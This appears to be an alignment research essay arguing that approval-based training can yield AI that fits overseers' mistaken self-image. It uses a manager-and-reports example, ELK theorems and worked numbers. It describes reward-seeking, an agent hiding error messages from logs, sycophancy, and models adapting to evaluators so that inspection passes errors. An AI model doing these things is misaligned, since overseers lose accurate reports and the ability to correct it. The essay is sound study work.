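# Approval-seeking AI that models its overseers' self-image instead of their actual preferences

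## Approval, preferences and what overseers believe they prefer

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on approval. People read the assistant's answers and record which ones they like, and the company adjusts the assistant to produce more answers like those. Developers use this method, which became famous with ChatGPT, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. The method assumes that what a person approves of is a fair guide to what that person prefers.

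People are sometimes wrong about what they prefer. Someone may sincerely believe that they like blunt criticism or short answers while their behavior suggests otherwise. An AI that learns from such a person's approval could act on that belief instead of the person's actual preference. The person would have trouble noticing, since they would check the AI's work against the same belief.

An overseer is a person, or a system standing in for one, that judges an AI's output. Developers use these judgements to train or check the AI. Approval is a favourable judgement that the overseer records, such as giving a high rating, choosing one output over another or passing a review.

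### How approval becomes training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect judgements of its outputs and fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements. Then they use the reward model to score the first model's answers and adjust the first model to raise its scores. Researchers call the first model the policy, meaning the rule by which it turns an input into an output.

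Overseers usually compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers have often kept only which answer was preferred and discarded how strongly. Some instead collect scores for single answers, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from ordinary users.

To turn a pile of comparisons into a score, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every output i has a hidden score r_i, and that the chance of an overseer picking i over j depends only on the gap between the two scores:

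P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the overseers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each recorded pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the response the overseer chose, so a confident wrong prediction gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one.

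This calculation uses a list of which outputs won and lost, without the reasons for the choices. Suppose three overseers each choose the shorter of two answers. One found that it answered the question, another believes on principle that good answers are short, and the third just liked the look of it. All three choices produce the same row of data. Training pushes the policy towards the outputs that won, whatever mixture of reasons lay behind the choices.

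Overseers approve of responses for different reasons, partly because developers instruct them very differently. Some overseers pick what they like. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely let them "use their own intuitions" about helpfulness. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down get even less guidance. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the rewards for an April 2025 model update, and later concluded that the data may have helped make the model sycophantic.

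Other overseers, many of them now AI systems, apply written principles. In Constitutional AI, developers give a language model a prompt, two answers and some principles from a written list, and the model picks the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely. Anthropic still uses a similar approach, in which its model Claude uses a written constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. In a related practice, developers give the judging model a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria that a person or another model wrote for that particular prompt.

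The line between overseers who apply written principles and those who pick on instinct is blurry. Lambert lists it as an open question whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values. The difference still matters, because when a person writes a principle for judging outputs to capture their own taste, they write down what they believe their taste to be. An overseer who applies that principle faithfully will reproduce any mistake in the belief, while one who picks on instinct may never consult the belief.

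### The manager and the reports

Suppose a manager gets a weekly report on their department from an AI assistant. Asked which kind of report they prefer, they say short ones without hesitating. When a one-page memo arrives, they read it once, feel well served, and click the thumbs-up. But when a ten-page report arrives, they go back to it before meetings, copy figures out of it, and make decisions based on something on page seven.

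Four different things are going on here, and ordinary speech would call nearly all of them "what the manager likes".

The manager's self-image is their belief that they prefer short reports. Here, "self-image" means only a person's beliefs about their own preferences, whether true or mistaken, not their general opinion of themselves.

The immediate reaction is how an output strikes the overseer at the moment of judging, whatever they believe they prefer. In the memo example, it is the feeling of being well served on reading the memo. Approval is the overseer's click, and it is the only one of the four that enters the training data.

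Judging by use, the manager actually prefers the long reports. "Actual preference" means what the overseer prefers by some stated measure, which must not rest on their own account or on the approval under test, or the comparison would be circular. Any particular measure is open to dispute. Perhaps the manager relies on long reports only because their own boss asks awkward questions, and would be happier in a job where one page was enough. A measure of satisfaction over a year might then support the manager's own account. The word "actual" therefore doesn't imply special knowledge of what the manager truly wants, and anyone who uses it should name the measure.

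*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them in AI responses with the ratings they then gave. Features the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and refusal language, correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities it did mention. This suggests that what people believe they prefer may differ from what they actually prefer, but it doesn't show that the participants were mistaken about themselves. Someone who says they value factual answers may reward answers that seem factual to them, and a crude text measure of factuality would miss that preference.

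Chen and colleagues call the ratings revealed preferences, because what people choose is usually taken to reveal what they want. That label would be a problem here, because a rating is a form of approval and can't also be the measure of actual preference when approval is in question. Their study bears on the gap between what people say and what they approve. The manager also has to worry about a second gap, between what they approve and what they use.

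### Three policies the manager might end up with

So far, the manager's belief and their immediate reaction both favour the memo. A third kind of output, a slide deck full of coloured charts, separates the two. The manager thinks slide decks are a waste of time and says so. When one arrives, it delights them more than the memo does, but they never open it again.

Now suppose that the assistant can send any of the three. What it sends depends on what its training has taught it to follow.

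| Policy | What its outputs follow | What it sends this manager |
|---|---|---|
| Self-image tracker | The manager's belief about what they prefer | The one-page memo |
| Preference tracker | What the manager prefers by the stated measure, here use | The ten-page report |
| Reaction tracker | How an output strikes the manager on arrival | The slide deck |

Without the slide deck, a reaction tracker and a self-image tracker would both send the memo, so nobody could tell them apart. A self-image tracker and a preference tracker can also produce the same output. For a notice that the office will close on Friday, the manager believes they want one line and uses only one line, so both trackers would send one line. Only a conflict case, in which self-image and actual preference favour different outputs, can distinguish the two.

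An AI may go through a great deal of training without meeting many such cases. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a toy version of the problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. An agent is trained to find the door in a maze where every door is red, and it scores perfectly. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it may go to the door or to something red, and you couldn't have predicted which from its training record.

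The row of the table that approval favours depends on how the manager judges the reports. If they grade each one against a checklist that begins "no longer than one page", the memo gets the highest rating and training favours the self-image tracker. If they give a thumbs up or down as soon as the file opens, the slide deck rates highest. If they waited until Friday, after a week of working with the report, the ten-page version might well rate highest. Knowing that the manager is wrong about themselves is therefore not enough to predict which tracker approval will produce.

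### Acting as if, and having as a goal

Calling a policy a self-image tracker describes its outputs but leaves open what is happening inside it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the general point with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so, because a human designer did the searching. They therefore distinguish a system's behavioral objective, which its behaviour appears to serve and which an ideal observer could work out by watching, from its mesa-objective, which the system itself uses to choose between possible outputs. A system may have a behavioral objective without having a mesa-objective.

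Under this distinction, two assistants can send the manager identical memos every week even though only one has approval as its goal. That assistant has some representation of how the manager will judge a memo, and it selects whatever it predicts will earn the thumbs-up. The other writes short memos because training has often rewarded them, and it contains nothing that corresponds to the manager or the manager's opinion.

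The two assistants would behave differently if they learned that the manager's standards had changed. If both were told that the manager now thinks long reports are best, the one that aims at approval would switch to them, while the other, if it is acting only from habit, would keep sending memos.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, turned this idea into a measurement. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents that implied opposite things about what the grader rewards, and compared how the copies behaved. In one task the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. A late checkpoint from an OpenAI o3 training run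 without safety training broke the promise 87% of the time after documents implying that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after documents implying that it rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A habit of finishing jobs would not by itself produce a gap like the late checkpoint's.

Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification. Their measurement can't separate the two while oversight is present, because both models base their behaviour on what they believe the grader rewards.

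An assistant counts as a self-image tracker if its memos follow what the manager believes they prefer in the cases that come up where this differs from what they actually prefer. It may do this out of habit, or because it means well and takes the manager at their word.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a model that performs well because it seeks approval owes much to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra. She asks the reader to imagine being an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are Saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are Schemers, who have their own plans and will behave well until they have the job. The child can judge candidates only by a work trial,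 in which all three kinds can perform well.

The child stands for the people who train an AI, and the candidates stand for the models that training might produce. In Cotra's examples, the evaluators are wrong about the world. A financial adviser model, for instance, earns approval by putting customers into a Ponzi scheme that looks like a wonderful investment. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) later drew on this line of thought to define sycophancy as seeking human approval "in unwanted ways".

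The manager, by contrast, knows everything they need to know about the department but is mistaken about their own preferences. This also makes the candidates harder to tell apart. A commenter under the essay observed that a Saint who was slightly wrong about your interests could also be dangerous. A Saint who asked the manager what they wanted, and believed the answer, would send the memo, as the Sycophant would.

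The other source is *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worried that a system trained on people's answers to questions might learn to report what a person would believe on seeing the evidence, even where the system itself had worked out something different. Such a system is an evaluation simulator. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that even perfect feedback on behaviour alone can't rule it out with certainty. In the original example, the fact hidden from the human was whether a diamond was still in its vault, but it could equally be a fact about the human, such as which reports they use.

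When a person is mistaken about their own preferences, an AI trained on their approval could follow either what they actually prefer or what they believe they prefer. It is hard to tell which it is following if the same person checks its work.

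## Why training for approval can favour an overseer's beliefs about their own preferences

The argument that training for approval tends to produce a self-image tracker has four premises:

1. Training adjusts the policy so that its outputs win more approval.
2. The better an output fits what the overseer believes they prefer, the more the overseer approves of it.
3. In some cases, what the overseer believes they prefer and what they actually prefer favour different outputs.
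4. In those cases, the policy has enough information to work out what the overseer believes.

If all four hold, training pushes the policy towards what the overseer believes they prefer, even where the belief is wrong.

Developers design training to raise approval, and people are sometimes wrong about their own preferences. People also tell their assistants what they like, so an assistant can often easily learn what they believe their preferences are. The premise most open to doubt is that people approve of responses that fit these beliefs.

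### What the highest-scoring policy does

Let S(x, y) be how well output y fits the overseer's self-image in situation x. Let V(x, y) be how strongly the overseer actually prefers that output, by whatever measure the tester has stated. Suppose for now that approval A depends only on S and rises with it:

A(x, y) = f(S(x, y)), with f strictly increasing

An increasing function preserves order, so the output with the highest S also gets the highest approval, whatever its V.

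Adding a reward model doesn't change this. If f(S) is the hidden score behind the overseer's choices, a Bradley-Terry model with enough comparisons will recover f(S) up to a constant, so the policy then trains against a copy of the overseer's self-image.

The policy usually can't observe S directly. It has some information I, such as the overseer's instructions and past ratings, and it does best by choosing the output with the highest expected approval, E[f(S(x, y)) | I]. V doesn't appear in this expression, so knowing V helps the policy only if it helps to predict S.

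Here are some invented scores out of ten for the manager:

| Output | Fit with self-image (S) | Actual preference (V) |
|---|---|---|
| One-page memo | 10 | 4 |
| Ten-page report | 2 | 9 |

If approval follows S alone, the memo scores 8 points higher. An assistant with a complete record of which files the manager opens would get no more approval than one that had only heard the manager say they like short reports.

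One objection is that people's beliefs about their preferences come partly from the preferences themselves. Someone who keeps going back to long reports may well notice that they rely on them. Suppose 100 managers all rely on long reports, but only 80 have noticed, and the other 20 believe they prefer memos. An assistant that knew only what managers use would send everyone long reports and win the approval of 80. An assistant that also knew what each manager believed would send memos to the other 20 and win the approval of all 100. The link between preferences and beliefs makes conflicts between them rarer, which weakens the overall push towards modelling beliefs, but the push is unchanged in the cases where they do conflict.

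Approval could also depend partly on V directly. Perhaps the manager half-remembers that last week's memo left them without a figure they needed, and rates this week's a little lower. Give self-image a weight w and actual preference the remaining weight:

A = wS + (1 − w)V

The memo scores 8 points higher on S and 5 points lower on V, so it wins when 8w > 5(1 − w), or when w is above about 0.38. It can therefore win even when self-image has less than half the weight in approval. A smaller gap in S or a larger one in V would raise the threshold.

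The assistant may also have better options than these two. A ten-page report with a one-page summary on top might score 8 on both measures. It would then beat the memo unless self-image had more than two-thirds of the weight. Training for approval does the most harm where no such compromise exists or the policy never tries one.

The argument fails if the manager bases approval on their immediate reaction, which favours the slide deck. Only measurement can show what approval is based on in practice.

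### Two theorems about fallible evaluators

A related argument comes from research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it has worked out, including facts its evaluators can't check. Friedl and colleagues state the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables affect which others. Circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for the agent's decisions and diamonds for utility, which here means the score used in training. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent can observe that variable when it decides.

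The main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but no instrument records it. The developers see only the same measurements, so they can't make the training score depend directly on whether the sun was shining. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements, but none from sunshine to the score.

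Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the answer that the agent itself considers most probable. They then add an evaluator, which forms its own best guess about the hidden variable Y and rewards answers that agree with it. If D is the agent's answer, the score is:

U = 1 if D is the value of Y that is most probable given what the evaluator observes, and U = 0 otherwise

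An evaluation simulator always gives this best guess. Christiano and colleagues called it the human simulator and contrasted it with a "direct translator", which puts its own picture of the situation into terms the human uses.

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected score under every set of conditions considered. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the answer most likely to be true. Occasional random mistakes aren't learnable. If an evaluator picks a wrong answer at random one time in ten, its most probable verdict is the true one, so telling the truth still earns the highest expected score.

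In the proof, the agent's score depends only on whether its answer matches the evaluator's, so its best policy is to predict the evaluator's answer and give it. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent this capable must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. So when the evaluator makes a mistake that the agent can learn about, the agent gives the evaluator's answer while believing a different one.

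Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. An agent that says what is true and one that says what the evaluator will conclude earn the same score on every training example. A training method that doesn't favour one perfect-scoring agent over another may therefore produce either. The theorem gives no probability for either outcome. It also doesn't cover methods that can tell the two agents apart in some other way, such as by examining the model's internals.

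### Applying the theorems to preferences

The argument here extends Friedl and colleagues' theorems to people who are wrong about their own preferences, a case they don't discuss and for which they haven't proved the theorems. Let the hidden variable Y be the overseer's actual preference, such as which report format the manager prefers, and let the evaluator's best guess be the overseer's self-image. The assistant's choice of format is then its answer to "Which format does this manager prefer?", and the manager approves if the answer matches what they believe.

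Suppose the assistant can see from the file server's records that the manager relies on long reports, and from the manager's instructions that they will approve of a memo. The assistant can then learn the manager's mistake, and by Theorem 5.1 the highest-scoring assistant sends the memo.

Without the records, the assistant's best guess would be that the manager actually prefers the memo, since most people who say they like short reports presumably do. It would send the same memo as before, but as an honest mistake. Both assistants are self-image trackers, but only the one with the records fits the theorem's description of an agent that believes one thing and reports another.

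Theorem 5.2 applies if training contains no conflict cases, for example when the manager rates only routine one-line notices. The first conflict case might come months later, when the assistant writes its first quarterly review.

Applying the theorems to preferences assumes that the hidden variable has a definite value, which it may not have. Christiano and colleagues limited their problem to unambiguous facts about the outside world and explicitly set aside the complexity and incoherence of human values. A preference has a definite value only relative to a stated measure, so anyone applying the theorems has to choose one measure and use it throughout.

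Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its score. That is reasonable for questions about the weather, which a forecast doesn't change, but reports can change the preferences of the people who read them. A manager who gets only memos for a year may reorganise their meetings around memos and come to prefer them by any measure. It is therefore safest to apply the theorem over periods short enough for the manager's preferences to stay roughly fixed.

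The evaluator in the formula above reasons from a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only because they lack information. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption too optimistic and suggest how a fuller treatment could drop it. The manager, for example, may have all the evidence about their own habits and still draw the wrong conclusion. Theorem 5.1 probably holds without the assumption, because its proof relies on the agent scoring when its answer matches the evaluator's, however the evaluator reached that answer.

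The most serious difficulty is that the hidden variable is now part of the evaluator. Sunshine can affect the developers' feedback only through what they observe and conclude, but an actual preference might affect approval without any belief being involved, as when the manager marks down a memo because of a vague sense that something is missing. The diagram would then need a direct arrow from the actual preference (V) to approval. Approval would depend on both V and the self-image (S), and the outcome would depend on their weights.

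### How far real training goes

The theorems compare agents that score perfectly, and real training rarely produces such agents. Whether a policy picks up an overseer's mistakes also depends on how often training rewards those mistakes and how easy they are to learn.

Some evidence comes from models trained with automated checkers of mathematics and code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of what happens when such checkers are wrong. Random errors mostly slowed learning. Systematic errors did more damage if the model could find outputs that triggered them. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic problems, a checker that wrongly rewarded the keyword "python" cut the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model didn't exploit a flaw that was rewarded only half the time. In these experiments, the damage depended on how much extra reward the flaw offered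 and how often the model already produced the triggering output.

People's ratings may not behave like an automated checker, but the same two factors should matter. Any assistant will write plenty of short memos before training begins, so it doesn't have to discover them by chance. The extra reward for memos depends on how consistently the manager judges by their beliefs about what they prefer. If they do so only half the time, and otherwise judge by how useful the last report was, the extra reward may be too small to matter.

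V might also be easier for the policy to learn than S. A language model has read a great deal about what makes reports useful before anyone rates its outputs. If a manager's mistake is unusual, the simplest rule that fits most of the ratings may be "write a useful report", which leaves occasional mistaken ratings unexplained. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) discuss this possibility in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, citing earlier experiments in which strong models learned from a weaker model's labels and corrected some of its errors, but not all. They suggest that errors persist where a simple but undesirable rule accounts for a lot of the feedback, as with sycophancy.

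An overseer's self-image may often be easier for an assistant to learn than their actual preferences. For example, a manager who relies on long reports may believe the opposite about themselves. That belief can be stated in one sentence, "I like short reports", which may already be in the assistant's instructions. The evidence that the manager relies on long reports is spread across months of file openings and meetings, and the assistant may not have access to it.

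Research on eliciting latent knowledge offers no general rule about whether a direct translator or a human simulator is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues found that penalising slow computation gives the direct translator some advantage, because a human simulator has to reproduce the human's reasoning, but they didn't think this solved the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* consider cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One proposed remedy is to reward the model for giving more varied answers, but this can fail in such cases because the model can use its internal state as a source of randomness and still simulate the human.

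All of this can happen even if the policy doesn't want approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists several things a policy might want, including a high reward on the current task and influence over how the AI behaves after deployment. A self-image tracker might have either of these motives, or it might want to give people what they ask for.

### Being wrong about the world and being wrong about oneself

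Overseers can also approve of the wrong outputs because they can't see everything the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In one example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the overseer reads. When the log doesn't mention one of the packages, the overseer can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. If the overseer thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, training teaches the agent to hide its errors.

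In their model, each sequence of events s has a true return G(s), which is its total value to the overseer. The overseer sees only O(s), the part of events that reaches the log, and has a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about how likely each possible sequence s′ is. They judge the log by the average return of the events they think may have produced it:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over every possible sequence s′

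Lang and colleagues showed that with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF leads to a policy that maximises the expected value of G_obs (how good events look to the overseer) instead of G (how good they actually are).

They then compared the policy that looks best to the overseer with one that is truly best for the overseer. Unless some policy is best by both standards, the policy that looks best must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the overseer overestimates the AI's work by more than they would under the truly best policy, which makes the work look better. In overjustification, the overseer underestimates the work by less, but achieving this leaves the overseer worse off. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much they did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

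The average gap between how good the work looks and how good it is equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The best-looking policy produces work that looks better than the truly best policy's work but is worse, so its gap is larger. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher, its average underestimate lower, or both.

In this model, the overseer knows what they value but is wrong or uncertain about what happened. The manager, by contrast, has read the whole memo but is wrong about how much it is worth to them.

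*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) offers a precise way to state the difference. It describes the value of an AI's behaviour as a weighted sum of the degrees to which features such as accuracy or brevity are present. Each weight represents how much the person likes that feature. The paper lists three obstacles to getting good judgements from people. A person may not see all of the behaviour. They may be unable to judge its features, as when a non-mathematician reads a proof. Or, like the manager, they may lack full access to their own weights.

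| Situation | Features that enter the judgement | Weights that enter the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate overseer | Actual | Actual |
| An overseer who wrongly thinks a report's figures are correct | Believed | Actual |
| An overseer who overrates how much they like brevity | Actual | Believed |

Lang and Forré set aside the problem of unknown weights. They note that RLHF usually assumes that people's choices reflect their weights, even when people couldn't state those weights. For simplicity, their main theory assumes that people can directly work out the value of what they observe. If the manager chooses according to a mistaken belief about their own weights, RLHF's usual assumption fails.

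It may be possible to treat a preference as another hidden fact about the world. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the work on hidden events, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the parameters of a person's reward can be modelled as a hidden variable. But in his version the person knows those parameters and the AI doesn't, so the manager's case needs the further assumption that the person is wrong about them too.

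Overestimates and underestimates can still be calculated with S in place of G_obs and V in place of G. With the scores given earlier, the manager underestimates the ten-page report by 7 points and overestimates the memo by 6. Switching from the report to the memo raises the overestimate from 0 to 6 and lowers the underestimate from 7 to 0. Under Lang and colleagues' definitions, the switch is both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Neither name fits well, because the assistant hasn't hidden or proved anything, and the manager held the false belief before the memo arrived.

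The two kinds of mistake also need different remedies. Lang and colleagues found that developers who know exactly what an overseer believes about hidden events can sometimes infer the overseer's true values from their choices. In four small simulated tests where standard RLHF had failed, this method found the truly best policy in three. In other situations, several different sets of values would produce the same choices, so further comparisons could not tell them apart.

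The ambiguity is much worse with self-image. If approval depends only on S, a manager who really prefers memos and a manager who only believes they do will give identical ratings to every pair of reports. Developers can't use the ratings to tell the two managers apart, so they need separate evidence of what each one prefers.

### What changes with many overseers

Developers rarely train on one person's approval. Pooling the judgements of many people removes some mistakes about preferences and leaves others untouched.

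To see which, suppose that all the overseers share the same actual preference V, and that overseer k's self-image gives an output the score

S_k = V + b + e_k

where b is a mistake they all share, and e_k is a private mistake that averages out to zero across people. The average score over many overseers approaches V + b. The private mistakes cancel, and the shared one stays however many people the developers recruit.

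Suppose 100 managers all rely on long reports, but 70 of them believe they prefer short ones. If they judge by their beliefs, a short memo will beat a long report in about 70% of comparisons. Asking 10,000 similar managers would make the developers more confident in the wrong answer. The errors would roughly cancel out if as many managers overrated their liking for detail as overrated their liking for brevity, and by the same amount.

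Mistakes that overseers don't share act much like random noise in the ratings, which training can often tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions and the model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. The tolerance varies between models, however, and another collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%.

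Partly shared mistakes fall in between. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, then averaging n judges gives as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth about two independent ones, and even a million would be worth less than 2.3. That correlation is plausible for AI judges, since Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models acting as judges together carried about two effective votes.

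If someone writes down principles that misdescribe their own taste, every AI judge that applies those principles will repeat the mistake. Adding more judges, or judges from different companies, won't remove it.

Overseers' actual preferences differ, so no single policy suits them all, and developers have reason to let the assistant adapt to each person. But an assistant that can tell who is judging can also learn each person's mistakes about their own preferences, because those mistakes no longer cancel out across overseers. It can send short memos to managers who overestimate how much they like brevity and long reports to those who overestimate how much they like detail, and win more approval from both groups.

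Harris and colleagues showed in a simple setting that a model can learn to adapt to its evaluator in this way. They trained a small language model to check users' answers to one-digit addition problems. The training rewarded the model for rejecting wrong answers, but also gave it a reward of varying size for accepting them. The model's prompt described how suggestible the current evaluator was. After training, the model accepted more wrong answers when the description implied a more permissive evaluator.

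When given a description of a strict evaluator, unlike any in training, the model wrongly accepted 22% of answers on average. Models trained without descriptions, or with shuffled ones, wrongly accepted about 48%. The model learned to use the description strongly in only six of nine training runs.

Harris and colleagues made the model more accurate by telling it after training that its evaluator was strict. An ordinary assistant gets its description of the evaluator from the user. If the manager writes "I like short reports" in the settings, that describes what the manager believes about their own preferences, and training for approval gives the assistant a reason to write for that belief.

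## Why the overseer's own inspection misses the resulting errors

A careful manager may check an assistant's memo by asking, "Is this what I want?" To answer, they compare the memo with what they believe about their own preferences. An assistant that has learned those beliefs writes the memo to fit them, so the memo passes. If a belief is wrong, the memo and the check are both wrong in the same way, and the manager misses the error.

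Overseers can't see these errors because they check the work against the same mistaken belief that produced them. A reviewer with more time or expertise has a better chance of finding a bug in a long program, but the manager can read every word of the memo twice and will still compare it with the wrong standard. This happens even though the manager is honestly giving their best guess about their own preferences.

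### A worked example

Suppose an assistant always chooses between two options, such as a short report and a long one. In 80% of cases, the overseer actually prefers the option they believe they prefer. In the other 20%, the conflict cases, they are wrong about which option they prefer. The overseer inspects every output and flags any that isn't the option they believe they prefer.

A self-image tracker aims for the option the overseer believes they prefer, and a preference tracker aims for the option they actually prefer. Each misses its target at random 5% of the time and gives the other option instead. These numbers are invented.

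Out of 1,000 cases, 800 are ordinary and 200 are conflict cases, where the overseer actually prefers one option but believes they prefer the other. In the ordinary cases, the self-image tracker picks an option the overseer neither prefers nor believes they prefer 40 times, and the overseer flags these outputs. In the conflict cases, it picks the option the overseer only believes they prefer 190 times, and the overseer flags none of these outputs. Because there are only two options, the other 10 outputs are what the overseer actually prefers, but the overseer flags them as errors.

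The preference tracker also makes 40 errors in the ordinary cases. In the conflict cases, it chooses the right option 190 times, and the overseer flags all 190 choices as errors. Its other 10 choices are wrong, but the overseer accepts them because they match the overseer's belief.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | Self-image tracker | Preference tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the overseer flags it | 40 | 40 |
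| Wrong, but the overseer passes it | 190 | 10 |
| Right, but the overseer flags it | 10 | 190 |
| Right, and the overseer passes it | 760 | 760 |
| **All flags** | **50 (5%)** | **230 (23%)** |
| **All errors** | **230 (23%)** | **50 (5%)** |

The overseer passes all 190 errors that the self-image tracker makes because of the overseer's mistaken self-image. They do catch its 40 random slips in the ordinary cases, which may make matters worse, since finding real errors can lead them to conclude that their inspection works.

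With more than two options, some misses in conflict cases would be wrong by both standards. This would change the totals slightly but not the 190.

### What a clean record is worth

Now suppose the overseer inspects 20 outputs and flags none of them. If the cases are independent, a self-image tracker has a 0.95 chance of passing each inspection and a preference tracker has a 0.77 chance. The chance of passing all 20 is about 36% for the self-image tracker and about 0.5% for the preference tracker. The clean record therefore favours the self-image tracker by

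(0.95 / 0.77)^20 ≈ 67 to 1

Here, 20 approvals in a row count against the idea that the assistant understands what the overseer wants, although most people would take them as a sign that it does. Someone who began by thinking a preference tracker and a self-image tracker equally likely should now be more than 98% sure that they have a self-image tracker. Someone who began at 10 to 1 in favour of the preference tracker should now favour the self-image tracker by almost 7 to 1.

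*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analysed a related effect in police line-ups. Each witness who picks out the suspect normally makes guilt more likely. But there is a small chance that the police ran the line-up so badly that nearly every witness would pick the suspect, guilty or not. As the number of unanimous witnesses grows, a biased line-up becomes the better explanation. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

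In the line-up, agreement eventually stops being evidence of guilt as more witnesses agree, and the probability of guilt falls back towards its initial 50%. The overseer's clean record is more misleading, because every case in which they find no error, starting with the first, is evidence that the AI is tracking their self-image rather than their actual preferences.

The figure of 67 to 1 applies only if the tester already knows that the overseer is mistaken in 20% of cases. An overseer who doesn't know this can also explain a clean record by concluding that they know themselves well and the assistant serves them well. Suppose they give even odds to being mistaken in 20% of cases or in none, and even odds to having either tracker. Three of the four combinations produce flags 5% of the time, and the fourth, a preference tracker working for a mistaken overseer, produces more. After 20 clean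 cases, the probability that the overseer has a preference tracker and the probability that they are mistaken each fall from 50% to about 34%.

An overseer who inspects the assistant's work and finds no errors would reasonably become more confident in their self-knowledge, even if the record was clean because the assistant had learned to agree with them. To interpret the record correctly, they need separate evidence of how often they are wrong about themselves.

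### Training on the flags

Developers who compared the two assistants by their flags would keep the self-image tracker, which is wrong more than four times as often as the preference tracker. Training on the flags would also make the preference tracker worse. Suppose the developers train it to give the other option in every case the overseer flags, and the training works perfectly. Of the 230 corrections, 40 fix an error and 190 replace a right answer with a wrong one, so its errors rise from 50 to 200 per 1,000 cases.

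Training reduces the self-image tracker's errors from 230 to 200 by removing its random slips. Both assistants then always give the option the overseer believes he or she prefers. The overseer flags nothing, even though each assistant is wrong in 20% of cases.

Something similar happens when AI models grade other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared judge models' estimates of other models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions with the true figures. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. Nobody had trained those models to please the judges, so their shared errors were a by-product. Training for approval directly rewards agreement with the overseer, so the bias could well be larger.

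### How often the overseer has to be wrong

The size of the effect depends on how often the overseer is mistaken. If that share is q and each tracker misses its target 5% of the time, the overseer flags the preference tracker at a rate of

0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.9q

The same expression gives the self-image tracker's true error rate.

| Share of cases in which the overseer is mistaken | Preference tracker's flag rate and self-image tracker's error rate | How far 20 clean cases favour the self-image tracker |
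|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 67 to 1 |
| 10% | 14% | 7 to 1 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 2% | 6.8% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.2 to 1 |

Below about 5%, random slips account for most of the flags on either assistant, and 20 clean cases give the overseer very little evidence about which one they have. At 1% or 2%, the effect is negligible for most purposes.

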